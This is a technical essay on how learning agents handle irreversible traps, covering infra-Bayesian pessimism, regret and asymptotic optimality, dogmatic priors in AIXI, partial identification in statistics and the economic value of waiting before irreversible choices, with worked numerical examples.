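Learning can be slow even without traps. In another of Kosoy's examples, an agent types bits into a terminal and gets a reward only when it has entered the right password. After a wrong password it starts again, so it can always recover, and it could reach any state quickly if it knew the password. But an agent that doesn't know a 40-bit password will need about half a trillion attempts on average.

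### One vague law or two laws

An infra-Bayesian agent might describe its situation with a single law, "G or B", which lets Murphy choose the world. If the agent ever presses the button, Murphy chooses B. The maximin value is therefore 0.5, and an agent that never presses has zero regret and fully meets the guarantee. If the world is actually G, this agent misses half of the reward it could have had for the rest of its life, but the guarantee gives no reason to consider its policy too cautious.

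In the two-arm example, adding a second law fixed this stubbornness, so suppose the agent's class also contains the law "G", which has a maximin value of 1. The regret is 0.5 × (1 − *q*) under "G" and 0.5 × *q* under "G or B". These are the same two numbers as before, so at least one of them is again 0.25 or more at any horizon. No policy can therefore meet the regret guarantee, which was empty when the class contained only one law.

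The agent can still rank its policies by their scores. If the law "G" has prior weight *w* and "G or B" has the rest, the score is

*w* × (0.5 + 0.5*q*) + (1 − *w*) × (0.5 − 0.5*q*) = 0.5 + (*w* − 0.5) × *q*

So the agent presses the button on the first day if *w* is above 0.5, and never if *w* is below 0.5. Safe play doesn't change *w*, because a working day is equally probable under both laws, so an agent that starts with *w* = 0.49 stays at 0.49 however long it plays safe.

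With the two arms, a tiny weight was enough to make the agent experiment, because it could stop after a small loss. Here experimenting puts the agent's whole remaining life at stake, so the threshold weight stays at one half however long that life is.

The vague law also makes the agent more cautious than a Bayesian who treats "G or B" as even odds. At *w* = 0.1, this Bayesian gives world G a probability of 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 and presses the button. The infra-Bayesian agent treats the whole vague law as B, so it stays at work. It isn't ignoring evidence, since by assumption there is none for even odds, but there is also none for B.

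The learning algorithms behind the regret bounds would err in the other direction. Kosoy's extension of UCB is optimistic about which law holds, so an agent that applied it to the button would act on "G", the law with the higher value, and press on the first day even if *w* were tiny. In world B, it would discover its mistake only when it could no longer undo it. Kosoy says that optimism fails badly when there are traps, and suggests being optimistic only about uncertainty that can be resolved with little loss and pessimistic about the rest.

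Kosoy regards infra-Bayesianism as, to a first approximation, orthogonal to the problem of traps. Kosoy said this to a researcher who had used pessimism to avoid traps in a realizable setting, and explained that infra-Bayesianism was a response to the lack of realizability. Both approaches use maximin, though, so Kosoy thought there might be some way to merge them. Matolcsi also calls traps an "independent concern", and says that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good model of what an agent should do when there might be traps.

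This is fair as a description of the theorems. Adding a vague law to the button problem leaves the worst-case regret at 0.25. But both problems affect the agent's behaviour. At *w* = 0.1, the vague law keeps the agent from pressing, and the agent will never learn anything that could change its decision. If infra-Bayesianism leaves traps to some other theory, its defenders can't use learning to answer the charge of pessimism in cases like this one.

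### An optimal policy without a guarantee

Kosoy points out that an optimal infra-Bayesian policy, the one with the highest score, still exists when the prior isn't learnable. In the button problem, the optimal policy is to press if *w* is 0.6 and to work if *w* is 0.4. For a prior over ordinary environments, the corresponding standard is Bayes-optimality, which requires the highest expected reward under the prior.

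One reason to prefer this standard is that regret depends on how one divides up the uncertainty. Suppose that when the agent presses the button, a fair coin inside the machine determines whether the rest of the agent's life will be worth 1 or 0 a day. This is a single environment with known probabilities, and every policy earns 0.5 a day on average, so every policy has zero regret. But if one describes the same situation as two possible worlds, G and B, with a probability of one half each, the worst-case regret is at least 0.25. The agent would have the same experiences with the same probabilities under either description, so its expected reward and the Bayes-optimal choice would also be the same.

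However, a Bayes-optimal policy does well only on average over the worlds in the prior. Kosoy objects in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that we observe only one universe, and that without further guarantees it isn't clear why such a policy would do well in it. An agent with *w* = 0.6 that presses the button in world B has made the Bayes-optimal choice but gets nothing for the rest of its life. Since the choice depends on *w*, an agent with a dogmatic prior can make the wrong one and never get a chance to correct it.

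Traps also make planning harder. Without them, an agent doesn't need to find the optimal policy exactly, because simple trial and error comes close in the long run. But when experiments can be irreversible, the agent has to plan them in advance, taking into account what each one would reveal and which options it would close off. Kosoy reports that approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard when there are traps, even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses, so no efficient method works in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

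Kosoy sees some room for looser approximations. For many NP-hard problems, researchers know or conjecture the best ratio to the optimum that an efficient method can guarantee, and planning with traps might have such a ratio too. But Kosoy doesn't know whether the problem is even harder than the usual NP-hard ones, which would make good approximations less likely.

A different approach, which Kosoy calls the "expanding safety envelope", lowers the standard. The agent starts with some actions it knows to be safe. By exploring these it may discover other safe actions, which it can explore in turn. The standard becomes the performance of the best policy that uses only actions whose safety the agent could discover in this way. This would work well if the button had a lamp beside it. Without the lamp, the only action the agent knows to be safe is going to work, from which it learns nothing about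 the button, so it never presses the button and still meets the standard perfectly.

### Experimenting on computations

Kosoy also proposes a metacognitive agent, which can act on the outside world and can also run any program and look at the output. It has beliefs about what programs will do, and it learns by running them. Kosoy assumes that running most programs does no irreversible harm, so the agent can recover from mistakes in running them. If it survives long enough, it can learn most facts about computations and use them to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy in the outside world.

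Kosoy has sketched a simple version. Suppose the agent can efficiently calculate what its prior predicts after any history, which gives it a simulator of the world as it understands it. In the simulator, it looks for simpler descriptions that it can plan with instead of the full prior, such as a short rule that marks certain actions as causing no long-term loss. It keeps searching as evidence comes in, so if a useful rule starts to hold later, the agent can use it from then on.

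This addresses the difficulty of computing a good policy more than the lack of evidence. In the button problem, the agent can use its simulator to work out what follows from *w*, but not whether *w* is right. Thinking helps only if the agent already has the information that distinguishes the two worlds and hasn't worked out the consequences. Before the first nuclear test, for example, some physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They couldn't safely test this, but they could calculate from what they already knew about nuclear reactions.

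### Betting on a favourable world

Kosoy has also speculated about how humanity has avoided traps so far. Perhaps the world is favourable enough that a single person or small group has rarely been able to lead all of humanity into a trap. History would then resemble learning in which each human life is one episode. For example, if someone presses a deadly button and dies, others can see what happened and avoid pressing it.

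To make the idea precise, Kosoy imagined a sequence of learners, each more powerful than the last, such as evolution, humanity and then an individual or small group. The first learner rarely falls into traps, and it doesn't explore long enough to make falling into one likely. For example, if its risk is one in a million per day and it explores for 10,000 days, its total risk is about 1%. The second learner starts with everything the first learned, and with that knowledge it also rarely falls into traps. The same is true of each later learner. In such a world, each new layer of reality is safe to explore for anyone who has studied the earlier layers.

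Another researcher objected that humans avoid traps by thinking, and gave the examples of nuclear deterrence and the ban on chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. Nobody can fully explore the present layer by experiment, because that would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy replied that the assumption was meant to describe the opposite case. People already know enough from earlier layers to see that nuclear war is a bad idea, and the aim is to describe the kind of world in which this knowledge reliably comes in time.

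The other researcher thought this worth studying, but would not trust an algorithm that is safe only in such worlds, because our world probably isn't one of them. A more specific worry concerned posterior sampling, a method in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts on it for a while. If the agent gave a 5% probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would do good, it would have a 5% chance of starting one in every learning period. Kosoy thought a suitable agent would discard that hypothesis before acting on it, but had only a rough idea of how to formalize this.

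In support of some optimism, Kosoy pointed out that early experimenters with electricity, magnetism and chemistry could not have known that they would not destroy the world, and that they had few other ways to make progress. Their good record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to write about an experiment that had destroyed the world. Kosoy also had doubts about the assumption that knowledge always arrives before the trap, since it may amount to little more than assuming that the prior is learnable, which in the button example would mean assuming that there is a lamp.

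### Doing well from wherever one has ended up

Regret compares the agent with what was possible from the start. One could ask for less, namely that the agent eventually does as well as anyone could from its present position. After a history *h*, let *V*(*h*) be the average reward that the agent can expect from then on, and let *V*\*(*h*) be the highest average that any policy could still achieve. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class,

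*V*\*(*h*) − *V*(*h*) → 0 with probability 1

as the history gets longer. A weaker version requires only that the average of this difference goes to zero.

An agent that has pressed the button in world B is in hell, but it passes this test because every policy is then worth 0. An agent that has pressed it in world G also passes, because every day is then worth 1. An agent that never presses passes in world B but fails in world G, where it keeps earning 0.5 when it could earn 1. To pass in both worlds, an agent must therefore be certain to press the button eventually in world G. Since the worlds look alike until it presses, it is just as certain to press in world B.

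Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved something similar for a much wider class of environments, including every one whose probabilities a computer can calculate. For any strongly asymptotically optimal agent and any event, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent eventually runs out of recognizable opportunities to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome "incapacitated" because destroying itself takes so little power that an advanced agent that can no longer find a way to do it must have lost a great deal of its power to act. They also proved a slightly weaker theorem for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

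The proof first shows that such an agent must keep trying every plan whenever the right circumstances come up again. Suppose it tried some plan *n* times and then gave up on it for good. There is another computable world that is identical to the real one up to that point, but in which the next attempt would bring the highest possible reward forever. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so in the second one it would miss that reward and fail the test. If one of these plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is less than one in 20,000.

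The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning no course of action that brings nearly the highest reward forever. World B satisfies this assumption and world G doesn't. But Cohen and colleagues note that the three most interesting agents known to be asymptotically optimal try everything even when a heaven is within reach.

The theorem concerns agents that can't rule out any computable world, however contrived, and that must eventually do well in all of them, so it doesn't condemn all exploration. An agent that considers a narrower class of worlds can rule out those where an action leads to heaven only on the thousand-and-first attempt. The theorem also doesn't establish how soon disaster comes. But it does show that asking only for eventual success won't rescue the guarantee, because even this lower standard forces the agent to take risks it should avoid. For example,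 one of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from a great enough height, and because he never tested it, he could never rule out that he was missing a huge opportunity.

A Bayes-optimal agent can make the same decision, as Cohen and colleagues show with an example. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it always gives 0. The agent's discount factor is 0.9. At the beginning, trying the second action once and returning to the first if it fails is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will always give 0 rises to 102/103. One more attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the certain 0.5, so the agent stops exploring for good, even if the second action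 would give 1 from step 200 on.

Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worth it, but the agent they propose leaves exploration to a mentor. A Bayes-optimal agent's prior affects when it stops exploring and what it misses by stopping.

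## Prior dependence on hypotheses that are never tested

An agent that earns 0.4 a day from a fixed routine may believe that any departure would bring permanent ruin. If it acts on this belief, it never departs from the routine, so it never sees anything that could prove the belief wrong. This can happen with any hypothesis that differs from its rivals only in what it predicts about actions the agent avoids, which is why *w* never changed in the button problem.

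Pure prediction is safer in this respect because a forecaster sees the next bit of a sequence whatever they forecast, so the data correct a bad prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall that for a forecaster who considers every computable sequence, switching from one standard prior to another changes the total number of errors only by a constant. They prove that agents have no comparable guarantee.

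### The dogmatic prior

They study AIXI, an idealized agent devised by Hutter. AIXI gives a positive prior weight to every environment whose probabilities a computer can approximate, updates the weights by Bayes' rule and picks the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run it, but theorists use it as a model of a perfect learner. The weighted average of all these environments is called a universal mixture. The weights can be any positive numbers, so there are many different priors to choose from.

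Leike and Hutter use this freedom to make AIXI follow almost any rule. They take a universal mixture *ξ*, a small positive number *ε*, and any computable policy *π*, such as "always pull the left lever". Rewards lie between 0 and 1. They then define an environment *ν* that behaves exactly like *ξ* as long as the agent follows *π*. The first time the agent does something else, *ν* sends it to hell, where every reward is 0 forever. The policy has to be computable because *ν* must work out what *π* would have done in order to notice a deviation. The new prior is the mixture

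*ξ*′ = ½ × *ν* + (*ε*/2) × *ξ*

This is still a universal mixture, because *ξ* already gives every environment some weight. The two weights add up to less than 1, but only their ratio affects the agent's choices.

While the agent follows *π*, *ν* and *ξ* assign the same probability to everything it sees. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the ratio alone, and the share of belief that goes to *ν* is always

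½ / (½ + *ε*/2) = 1/(1 + *ε*)

With *ε* = 0.1 this is about 0.91, on the first day and on the millionth.

If the agent continues with *π*, both parts of the mixture predict the same average reward, *V*. If it deviates, it gets 0 under *ν* and at most 1 under *ξ*, so its expected reward is at most *ε*/(1 + *ε*), or about 0.09 in the example, which is less than *ε*. So whenever *V* is above *ε*, the only optimal action is the one that *π* prescribes, and the agent deviates only if it expects almost no reward from *π*. Leike and Hutter call this mixture a dogmatic prior, because fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology.

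Because the agent discounts the future, its first *k* steps carry nearly all the weight if *k* is large enough. We can choose *ε* small enough that *V* stays above it throughout those steps. AIXI's total reward is then arbitrarily close to that of *π* in every environment.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and *π* gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior averages about a third per bit, although it could average a half by tossing a coin. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm that gives some reward. There is even a prior under which doing nothing is almost the best policy.

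Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of the reward its own policy will earn converges to the truth, so its mistakes concern the actions it doesn't take. They also give two cases in which AIXI avoids this problem. An agent that cares only about the next reward succeeds at predicting sequences, because it disregards any later hell. If every environment in the class is a communicating MDP, none contains a permanent hell, and a Bayes-optimal agent whose horizon keeps growing approaches the best possible performance.

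*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a broader version of the construction, in which every environment has a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows *π* but punishes deviation. The prior gives the twin much more weight than the original. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extend the problem to groups of agents. They prove that for any shared environment and any combination of deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which every agent responds optimally and observes nothing that contradicts its beliefs. Their agents also have beliefs about themselves, which can make the problem worse, because an agent may take its deviation alone as evidence that it is in a universe with low rewards.

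### Exploration and its price

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward would justify. The agent BayesExp sets aside periods for exploration whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which it lowers over time. Cohen and colleagues explain that if the prior's uncertainty is finite, the agent has only a finite amount to learn, so these periods become rarer. BayesExp meets the weaker version of asymptotic optimality from the last section, whatever universal prior it starts with.

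Thompson sampling, the posterior sampling described in the last section, is another way to explore. With the dogmatic prior at *ε* = 0.1, each draw has a one in eleven chance of selecting a hypothesis other than the hell environment. After 50 draws, the chance of having drawn hell every time is below 1%, so if the other hypotheses recommend deviating, the agent will almost certainly have tried it. Deviating rules out the hell environment if it is not the true one, and otherwise puts the agent in hell.

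For this reason, Leike and Hutter doubt that exploration is a satisfactory answer. BayesExp sometimes has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and an agent that walks into a trap, like the one in world B, still meets the standard. Ten years later, Meulemans and colleagues still describe safe exploration that can overcome dogmatic beliefs as a critical open challenge.

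### Hell as a law and hell inside a law

AIXI averages over its hypotheses, so the dogmatic prior isn't a product of worst-case reasoning. To see what pessimism adds, suppose that staying with the routine is worth 0.4 a day under every law. Under an ordinary law, deviating is worth 0.9. Under a hell law, which has prior weight *h*, deviating is worth 0. An infra-Bayesian agent averages between laws, so it scores deviating at

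(1 − *h*) × 0.9 + *h* × 0 = 0.9 × (1 − *h*)

It deviates if this exceeds 0.4, that is, if *h* is below 5/9, or about 0.56. A Bayesian with the same two hypotheses would do the same calculation, and neither agent would ever revise *h* by staying. The threshold depends on how much the routine is worth. If staying were worth only 0.1, the agent would deviate at any *h* below about 0.89.

Now suppose the agent has a single law that allows both the ordinary outcome and hell. Murphy picks hell if the agent deviates, so deviating is worth 0 and the agent stays. It would stay even if the routine were worth only 0.001. Scenarios inside a law don't have weights, so including hell is enough to keep the agent from deviating. A cap on the probability of hell, like the cap on strokes in Kosoy's reply, avoids this. With a cap of 10%, deviating is worth at least 0.81, and the agent deviates.

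If the class also contains the ordinary law, the agent still treats all of the vague law's weight as weight on hell, just as it treated "G or B" as B in the button problem.

Infra-Bayesian agents may therefore be more exposed to this problem than AIXI. A prior over complete environments is dogmatic only if its weights favour an environment that punishes deviation, whether by design or by bad luck. But a law that constrains only what happens under the routine allows hell after a deviation, even if nobody thought of hell when choosing the prior. The agent then deviates only if the laws that guarantee 0.9 have a combined weight above 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

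### Keeping only the most probable models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is pessimistic without taking every conceivable disaster seriously. The agent starts with an ordinary Bayesian prior over complete world-models, one of which is true. At each step, it lists the models in order of current probability, highest first, until their total probability is strictly greater than a chosen number *β*. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among the listed models. An agent with *β* = 0.95 is called "95% pessimistic".

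Suppose the ordinary model has probability 0.9 and the hell model 0.1. If *β* is 0.89, the ordinary model's probability exceeds *β*, so it is the only model on the list, and the agent deviates to get 0.9 a day. If *β* is 0.9, the ordinary model's probability equals *β* but doesn't exceed it, so the agent adds the hell model. Deviating is now worth 0 in the worst case, and the agent stays to get 0.4. A model's probability determines whether it gets onto the list, but not how much it counts once it is there.

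| Rule | When the agent deviates (0.4 for staying, 0.9 or 0 for deviating) |
|---|---|
| Separate laws, hell with weight *h* | *h* below about 0.56 |
| One law that allows hell without limit | Never |
| Cohen and Hutter's list, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | *β* below 0.9 |

The rule usefully lets a designer choose roughly how improbable a disaster must be before the agent ignores it. But the result also depends on how finely the models divide up the possibilities. Suppose a hundred ordinary models replace the one, each with a probability of 0.009, and they differ only in an irrelevant detail that the agent hasn't observed yet. Together they still have a probability of 0.9. But the hell model, at 0.1, is now the most probable single model, so it goes onto the list first and the agent stays whatever the value of *β*.

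More data would bring the models on the list into agreement about what the agent will see if it keeps to its policy, and Cohen and Hutter prove a version of this. However, data collected under that policy won't distinguish the ordinary model from a hell model that differs only in what it predicts if the agent deviates. Cohen and Hutter accept this because their pessimism is meant to discourage novelty, and they rely on a mentor to show the agent anything new.

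### Parameters that the data never reach

Statisticians know the same difficulty from problems where nobody is choosing actions. Suppose one electricity meter serves two flats, and years of readings establish that together they use 300 units a month. The total is identified, meaning that enough data would determine it, but the first flat's use isn't, because any figure from 0 to 300 fits the readings equally well.

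A Bayesian can still calculate a probability for every figure, if they start with a prior over both flats' use. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, calls this no free lunch, because for some quantities the probabilities after seeing the data are identical to those before. In the example, the first flat's share of the total can be such a quantity. The posterior has two parts:

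P(first flat's use | readings) = the sum, over all possible totals, of P(first flat's use | total) × P(total | readings)

The readings appear only in the second factor. They can change belief about the first flat's use by making the total clearer, but they never change belief about that flat's use given the total. Someone who initially considers every split equally likely ends up 90% sure that the first flat uses between 15 and 285 units. Someone who is certain that neither flat uses more than 55% of the total ends up certain that the first flat uses between 135 and 165. More readings won't bring their beliefs closer together.

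Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, worked out the form of such posteriors in large samples and compared Bayesian intervals with frequentist ones. The Bayesian interval eventually lies inside the range that the data allow, as 15 to 285 lies inside 0 to 300. A frequentist interval has to be reliable wherever the truth lies in that range, so it can't leave out the ends. The Bayesian interval is narrower because of the prior, although it may look as if the readings had ruled out the ends.

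An agent that follows a dogmatic prior is in much the same position as the statistician. Its experience identifies the consequences of its own policy but doesn't change what it believes, given those consequences, about what would happen if it deviated. The statistician would have to install a second meter to find out, whereas the agent can choose to deviate, though it learns the result only if it survives.

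Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, remove the part of the prior that data can't revise. They keep a single prior for the identified quantity, here the total. For the rest, they use every conditional prior consistent with it, including one that assigns all 300 units to the first flat. They apply Bayes' rule to each prior and report the range of answers. The average use of the first flat could be anything from 0 to 300. If the researcher also knows that the first flat uses at least as much as the second, the range shrinks to between 150 and 300, and every prior in the set gives a probability of 1 that the first flat uses more than 100.

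This matters more in some cases than in others. Giacomini and Kitagawa applied the method to a standard model of monetary policy. When they assumed only the directions of certain effects, the unrevisable prior largely determined the usual Bayesian results, and adding further restrictions reduced its influence. In the oil-market example in *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026), the robust intervals for the effects of a supply shock are similar to the standard ones, because the data and restrictions leave little room for the prior to affect them.

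Giacomini and Kitagawa don't argue that everyone should use many priors. Their method is for drawing conclusions from data, but others have used it to make decisions. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) studies a decision-maker who has one prior over what the data can reveal and many possible beliefs about the rest. This resembles an infra-Bayesian prior over laws, which averages over what the agent can learn from experience and keeps a set of possibilities for what it can't.

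But maximin is unhelpful when applied to the whole set in the hell example. Following the routine reveals nothing about the value of deviating, so the set includes the belief that deviating certainly leads to hell, and the agent keeps to the routine. Giacomini and Kitagawa's approach removes the arbitrary weight *h*, but the choice then depends on which beliefs the set includes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses the set because any single prior would influence policy even with unlimited data, but it evaluates policies by regret instead of the plain worst case.

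### Starting from almost nothing

This trouble can arise even where the data are informative. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) shows that whether an agent with very weak beliefs can learn from such data depends on its set of priors. Walley's work had already shown that total ignorance is permanent. If the set contains every possible prior, the probability of any event can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and this remains true after any amount of data.

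Walley's alternative was a near-ignorant set of priors, which allows any probability from 0 to 1 for the next outcome but constrains some other quantities. Those constraints can be enough to make learning possible. In a popular version, the imprecise Dirichlet model, each prior acts like a fixed number of imaginary past observations, and the set contains every way of dividing them among the outcomes. With two imaginary observations and 98 real patients, of whom 30 are ill, the probability that the next patient is ill lies between 30/100 and 32/100.

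This works if the doctor can see directly who is ill. Suppose instead that the doctor sees only the results of a test that occasionally gives a false positive or a false negative, at known rates. Piatti and colleagues prove that the probability that the next patient is ill still ranges from 0 to 1, regardless of the results and the number of patients tested.

The doctor learns nothing about the next patient because the set contains priors under which nearly everyone is almost certainly healthy. Under such a prior, even a long series of positive results is most likely a series of errors. Enough positive results would outweigh any one of these priors, but for every finite number of results, the set contains a prior too extreme for them to outweigh. A perfect test would prevent this, because a positive result would be impossible if nobody were ill. With an error rate of one in a billion, that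 result would be only very improbable, and the doctor would still learn nothing about the next patient.

More formally, suppose the data have positive probability at the points where a quantity reaches its highest and lowest values, and the set of priors allows expectations all the way to both extremes. The theorem says that, under some continuity conditions, the set still allows them after updating on the data. Unlike in the electricity meter example, the test results do contain information about how many people are ill. An ordinary Bayesian with a moderate prior would learn the proportion well, but the extreme priors in the set prevent learning here.

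Piatti and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for weak beliefs that are still stronger than near-ignorance. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold such beliefs by giving separate laws fixed weights before any data arrive, because it then can't switch to a more extreme prior each time the evidence grows. But if it puts a near-ignorant set inside a single law, the problem returns, and the agent can stay pessimistic even about something it gets evidence on every day.

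### Reasons for ruling out hell

Simplicity is the most common reason for giving hell hypotheses little weight. AIXI's usual prior halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. The program for an environment that punishes deviation from *π* normally has to describe *π* and the punishment as well as the ordinary environment. If this adds 20 bits, the hell version has about a millionth of the ordinary version's weight, far below the threshold of 0.56. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes favourably how an agent with such a prior would explore. AIXI begins very uncertain, tries whatever it expects to be useful, and stops exploring once it is sure enough about its environment. No other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior.

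That guarantee is relative to the prior, and program length depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter obtain a dogmatic prior by choosing a language (strictly, a universal Turing machine) in which the hell environment is short. They consider such machines unnatural and suggest requiring that a natural machine be easy to describe on some reference machine, and that the reference machine be easy to describe on it. But this only moves the choice to the reference machine. The dogmatic machine also meets the second requirement easily, since at *ε* = 0.001 this takes only about 10 extra bits. They report that Markus Müller's earlier attempt to define natural machines without a reference point failed mathematically.

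Even in a sensible language, simplicity counts mainly against complicated dogmas. "Do nothing" is a very short policy, so a hell that punishes any action at all is also short. One can reply that a heaven that rewards any action is just as short. Suppose hell and heaven each have weight *h*, with heaven worth 1 a day. Deviating then scores

(1 − 2*h*) × 0.9 + *h* × 0 + *h* × 1 = 0.9 − 0.8*h*

Since *h* can't exceed 0.5, this is at least 0.5, and the agent always deviates. This is a good reply for a Bayesian, and for a pessimist who puts heaven and hell in separate laws. But if one law contains both, Murphy never chooses heaven.

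For laws, simplicity can also work in the opposite direction. An environment must specify what happens after every action, so including hell usually makes its description longer. A law can leave the outcomes of some actions unspecified. "The routine yields 0.4" is shorter than "the routine yields 0.4 and deviating yields 0.9", and only the longer law rules out hell. If these are the only two laws and the extra clause adds one bit, the longer law has a weight of one third, below the 0.44 needed for the agent to deviate. A general law covering all actions might be shorter than either, but the agent would then need a reason to believe that the law holds for actions it has never tried.

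Other agents' experience can supply such a reason. Suppose that under one law, deviating has a 90% chance of ruining anyone who tries it and is otherwise worth 0.9, and that the agent gives this law a weight of 0.9. Deviating scores only 0.17, so the agent stays. Then it sees another agent deviate and come to no harm. The weight of the law falls to about 0.47, deviating scores about 0.52, and the agent tries it. Observation can also justify caution, because if the other agent had been ruined, the first would have had a better reason to stay than any prior could give it.

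However, the environment in Leike and Hutter's proof punishes only the agent's own deviations. Any number of others can deviate safely in that environment, so their survival doesn't change the weight the agent gives it. To dismiss the environment, the agent has to assume that the world treats it like everyone else. This assumption is reasonable, and simple in most description languages, but the agent can test it only by deviating.

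## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

An agent that will know more next year can have a good reason to put off an irreversible choice even if it isn't a pessimist, because waiting lets it act on what it learns. An agent can also hold back for a different reason, because it will never learn more and so assumes the worst.

Suppose a permanent project pays 10 in a good state of the world and −8 in a bad one, and each state has a probability of one half. Delay takes 1 off the payoff, so a late start brings 9 or −9. Never starting is worth 0. Starting now is worth

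½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = 1

If the agent will learn the state before the late start, it can go ahead in the good state and drop the project in the bad one. Waiting is then worth

½ × 9 + ½ × 0 = 4.5

If the agent will learn nothing, starting late is worth ½ × 9 − ½ × 9 = 0, no better than never starting. So an agent that maximizes expected value waits if it will learn something by waiting, and otherwise starts at once.

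A maximin agent with the same single probability would do the same. But suppose it knows only that the probability of the good state is between 0.3 and 0.7. In the worst case, waiting for news is worth 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 and starting now is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = −2.6, so this agent also waits when news is coming. When no news is coming, it never starts, because 0 is better than −2.6, whereas a Bayesian who spreads belief evenly over the interval starts at once.

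The difference between the two agents is residual pessimism. With a narrower interval of 0.45 to 0.55, starting now would be worth at least 0.1, and the maximin agent would start too.

### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) worked out the value of waiting for news. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher considered land that a developer can build on now or later but can never restore. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk. In the project example, such a planner would compare an average of 1 now with an average of 0 later and start at once, even with news coming.

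Arrow and Fisher called the missing quantity quasi-option value. It is the value of postponing the step when news will arrive, minus the value of postponing it when no news will arrive. In the example this is 4.5 − 0 = 4.5. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it for any postponed project as

the expected value of the best choice in each state − the expected value of the best single choice for all states

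This can't be negative, since an agent can always ignore the news and make the single choice anyway. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion.

Investment theorists use a similar quantity, the value of the option to postpone, and Fisher argued that the two are equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that they can differ. The value of the option to postpone is how much better the agent can do when it may wait and learn than when it must decide now or never. In the example it is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, because the agent could get 1 by starting at once.

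Quasi-option value is zero if no new information will ever arrive. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains in its guidance on environmental policy that delay gains nothing when nobody can resolve the ignorance. The button problem from the discussion of traps is such a case, because working days never reveal which world the agent is in. An agent that refuses to press the button therefore can't justify its refusal as keeping its options open until it knows more.

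Few studies have measured how much the value of waiting matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests are worth. In a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents placed a high value on learning more before they committed. The compensation they wanted for deciding now instead of a year later was more than 75% of what they were willing to pay for cleaner water.

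### When better information favours flexibility

For an all-or-nothing permanent step, the prospect of better information can only strengthen the case for waiting. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a short proof. Information doesn't change the expected value of taking the step, because the agent then has no choices left, and it can only raise the expected value of waiting.

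Waiting may still be worth less than starting now. Suppose a test of the project is right 80% of the time in either state. After a good result, a late start is worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 9 = 5.4. Good results come half the time, and the agent drops the project after a bad one, so waiting is worth 2.7. If the test is right only 60% of the time, waiting is worth 0.9, and the agent should start now.

Many steps are a matter of degree, such as how much farmland to pave over. For these, Epstein takes the best expected value the agent can achieve after a first choice *x*, and calculates how much it rises when *x* increases slightly. This marginal value depends on the agent's beliefs when it makes its second choice. If it is a convex function of those beliefs, meaning that its average at two beliefs is at least as high as its value at the average belief, better information raises the best *x*. This is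 because better information spreads the agent's later beliefs further apart, which raises the average of a convex function. If the marginal value is concave, better information lowers the best *x*. If it's neither, the direction depends on the particular information.

Suppose a planner is deciding how much farmland to pave. Leaving an extra acre unpaved is useful later only if the planner then wants to keep it, since otherwise the planner can pave it and lose nothing. The acre's later value is therefore the larger of zero and the expected benefit of keeping it. This maximum is convex in the planner's beliefs, so the prospect of better information leads the planner to pave less now.

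Saving works differently. Money that someone spends today is gone, so one might expect the prospect of better information to make people save more. Epstein finds that this depends on a number *α*, which measures how much a person dislikes risk in proportion to their wealth. Suppose someone divides their wealth between three years. Savings earn nothing in the first year, and in the second they either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal chances. If the person will learn the return before deciding how much to spend in the second year, then, by Epstein's formula,

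- with *α* = 0.5, they save about 74% of their wealth in the first year instead of 72%
- with *α* = 2, they save about 70.3% instead of 71.1%

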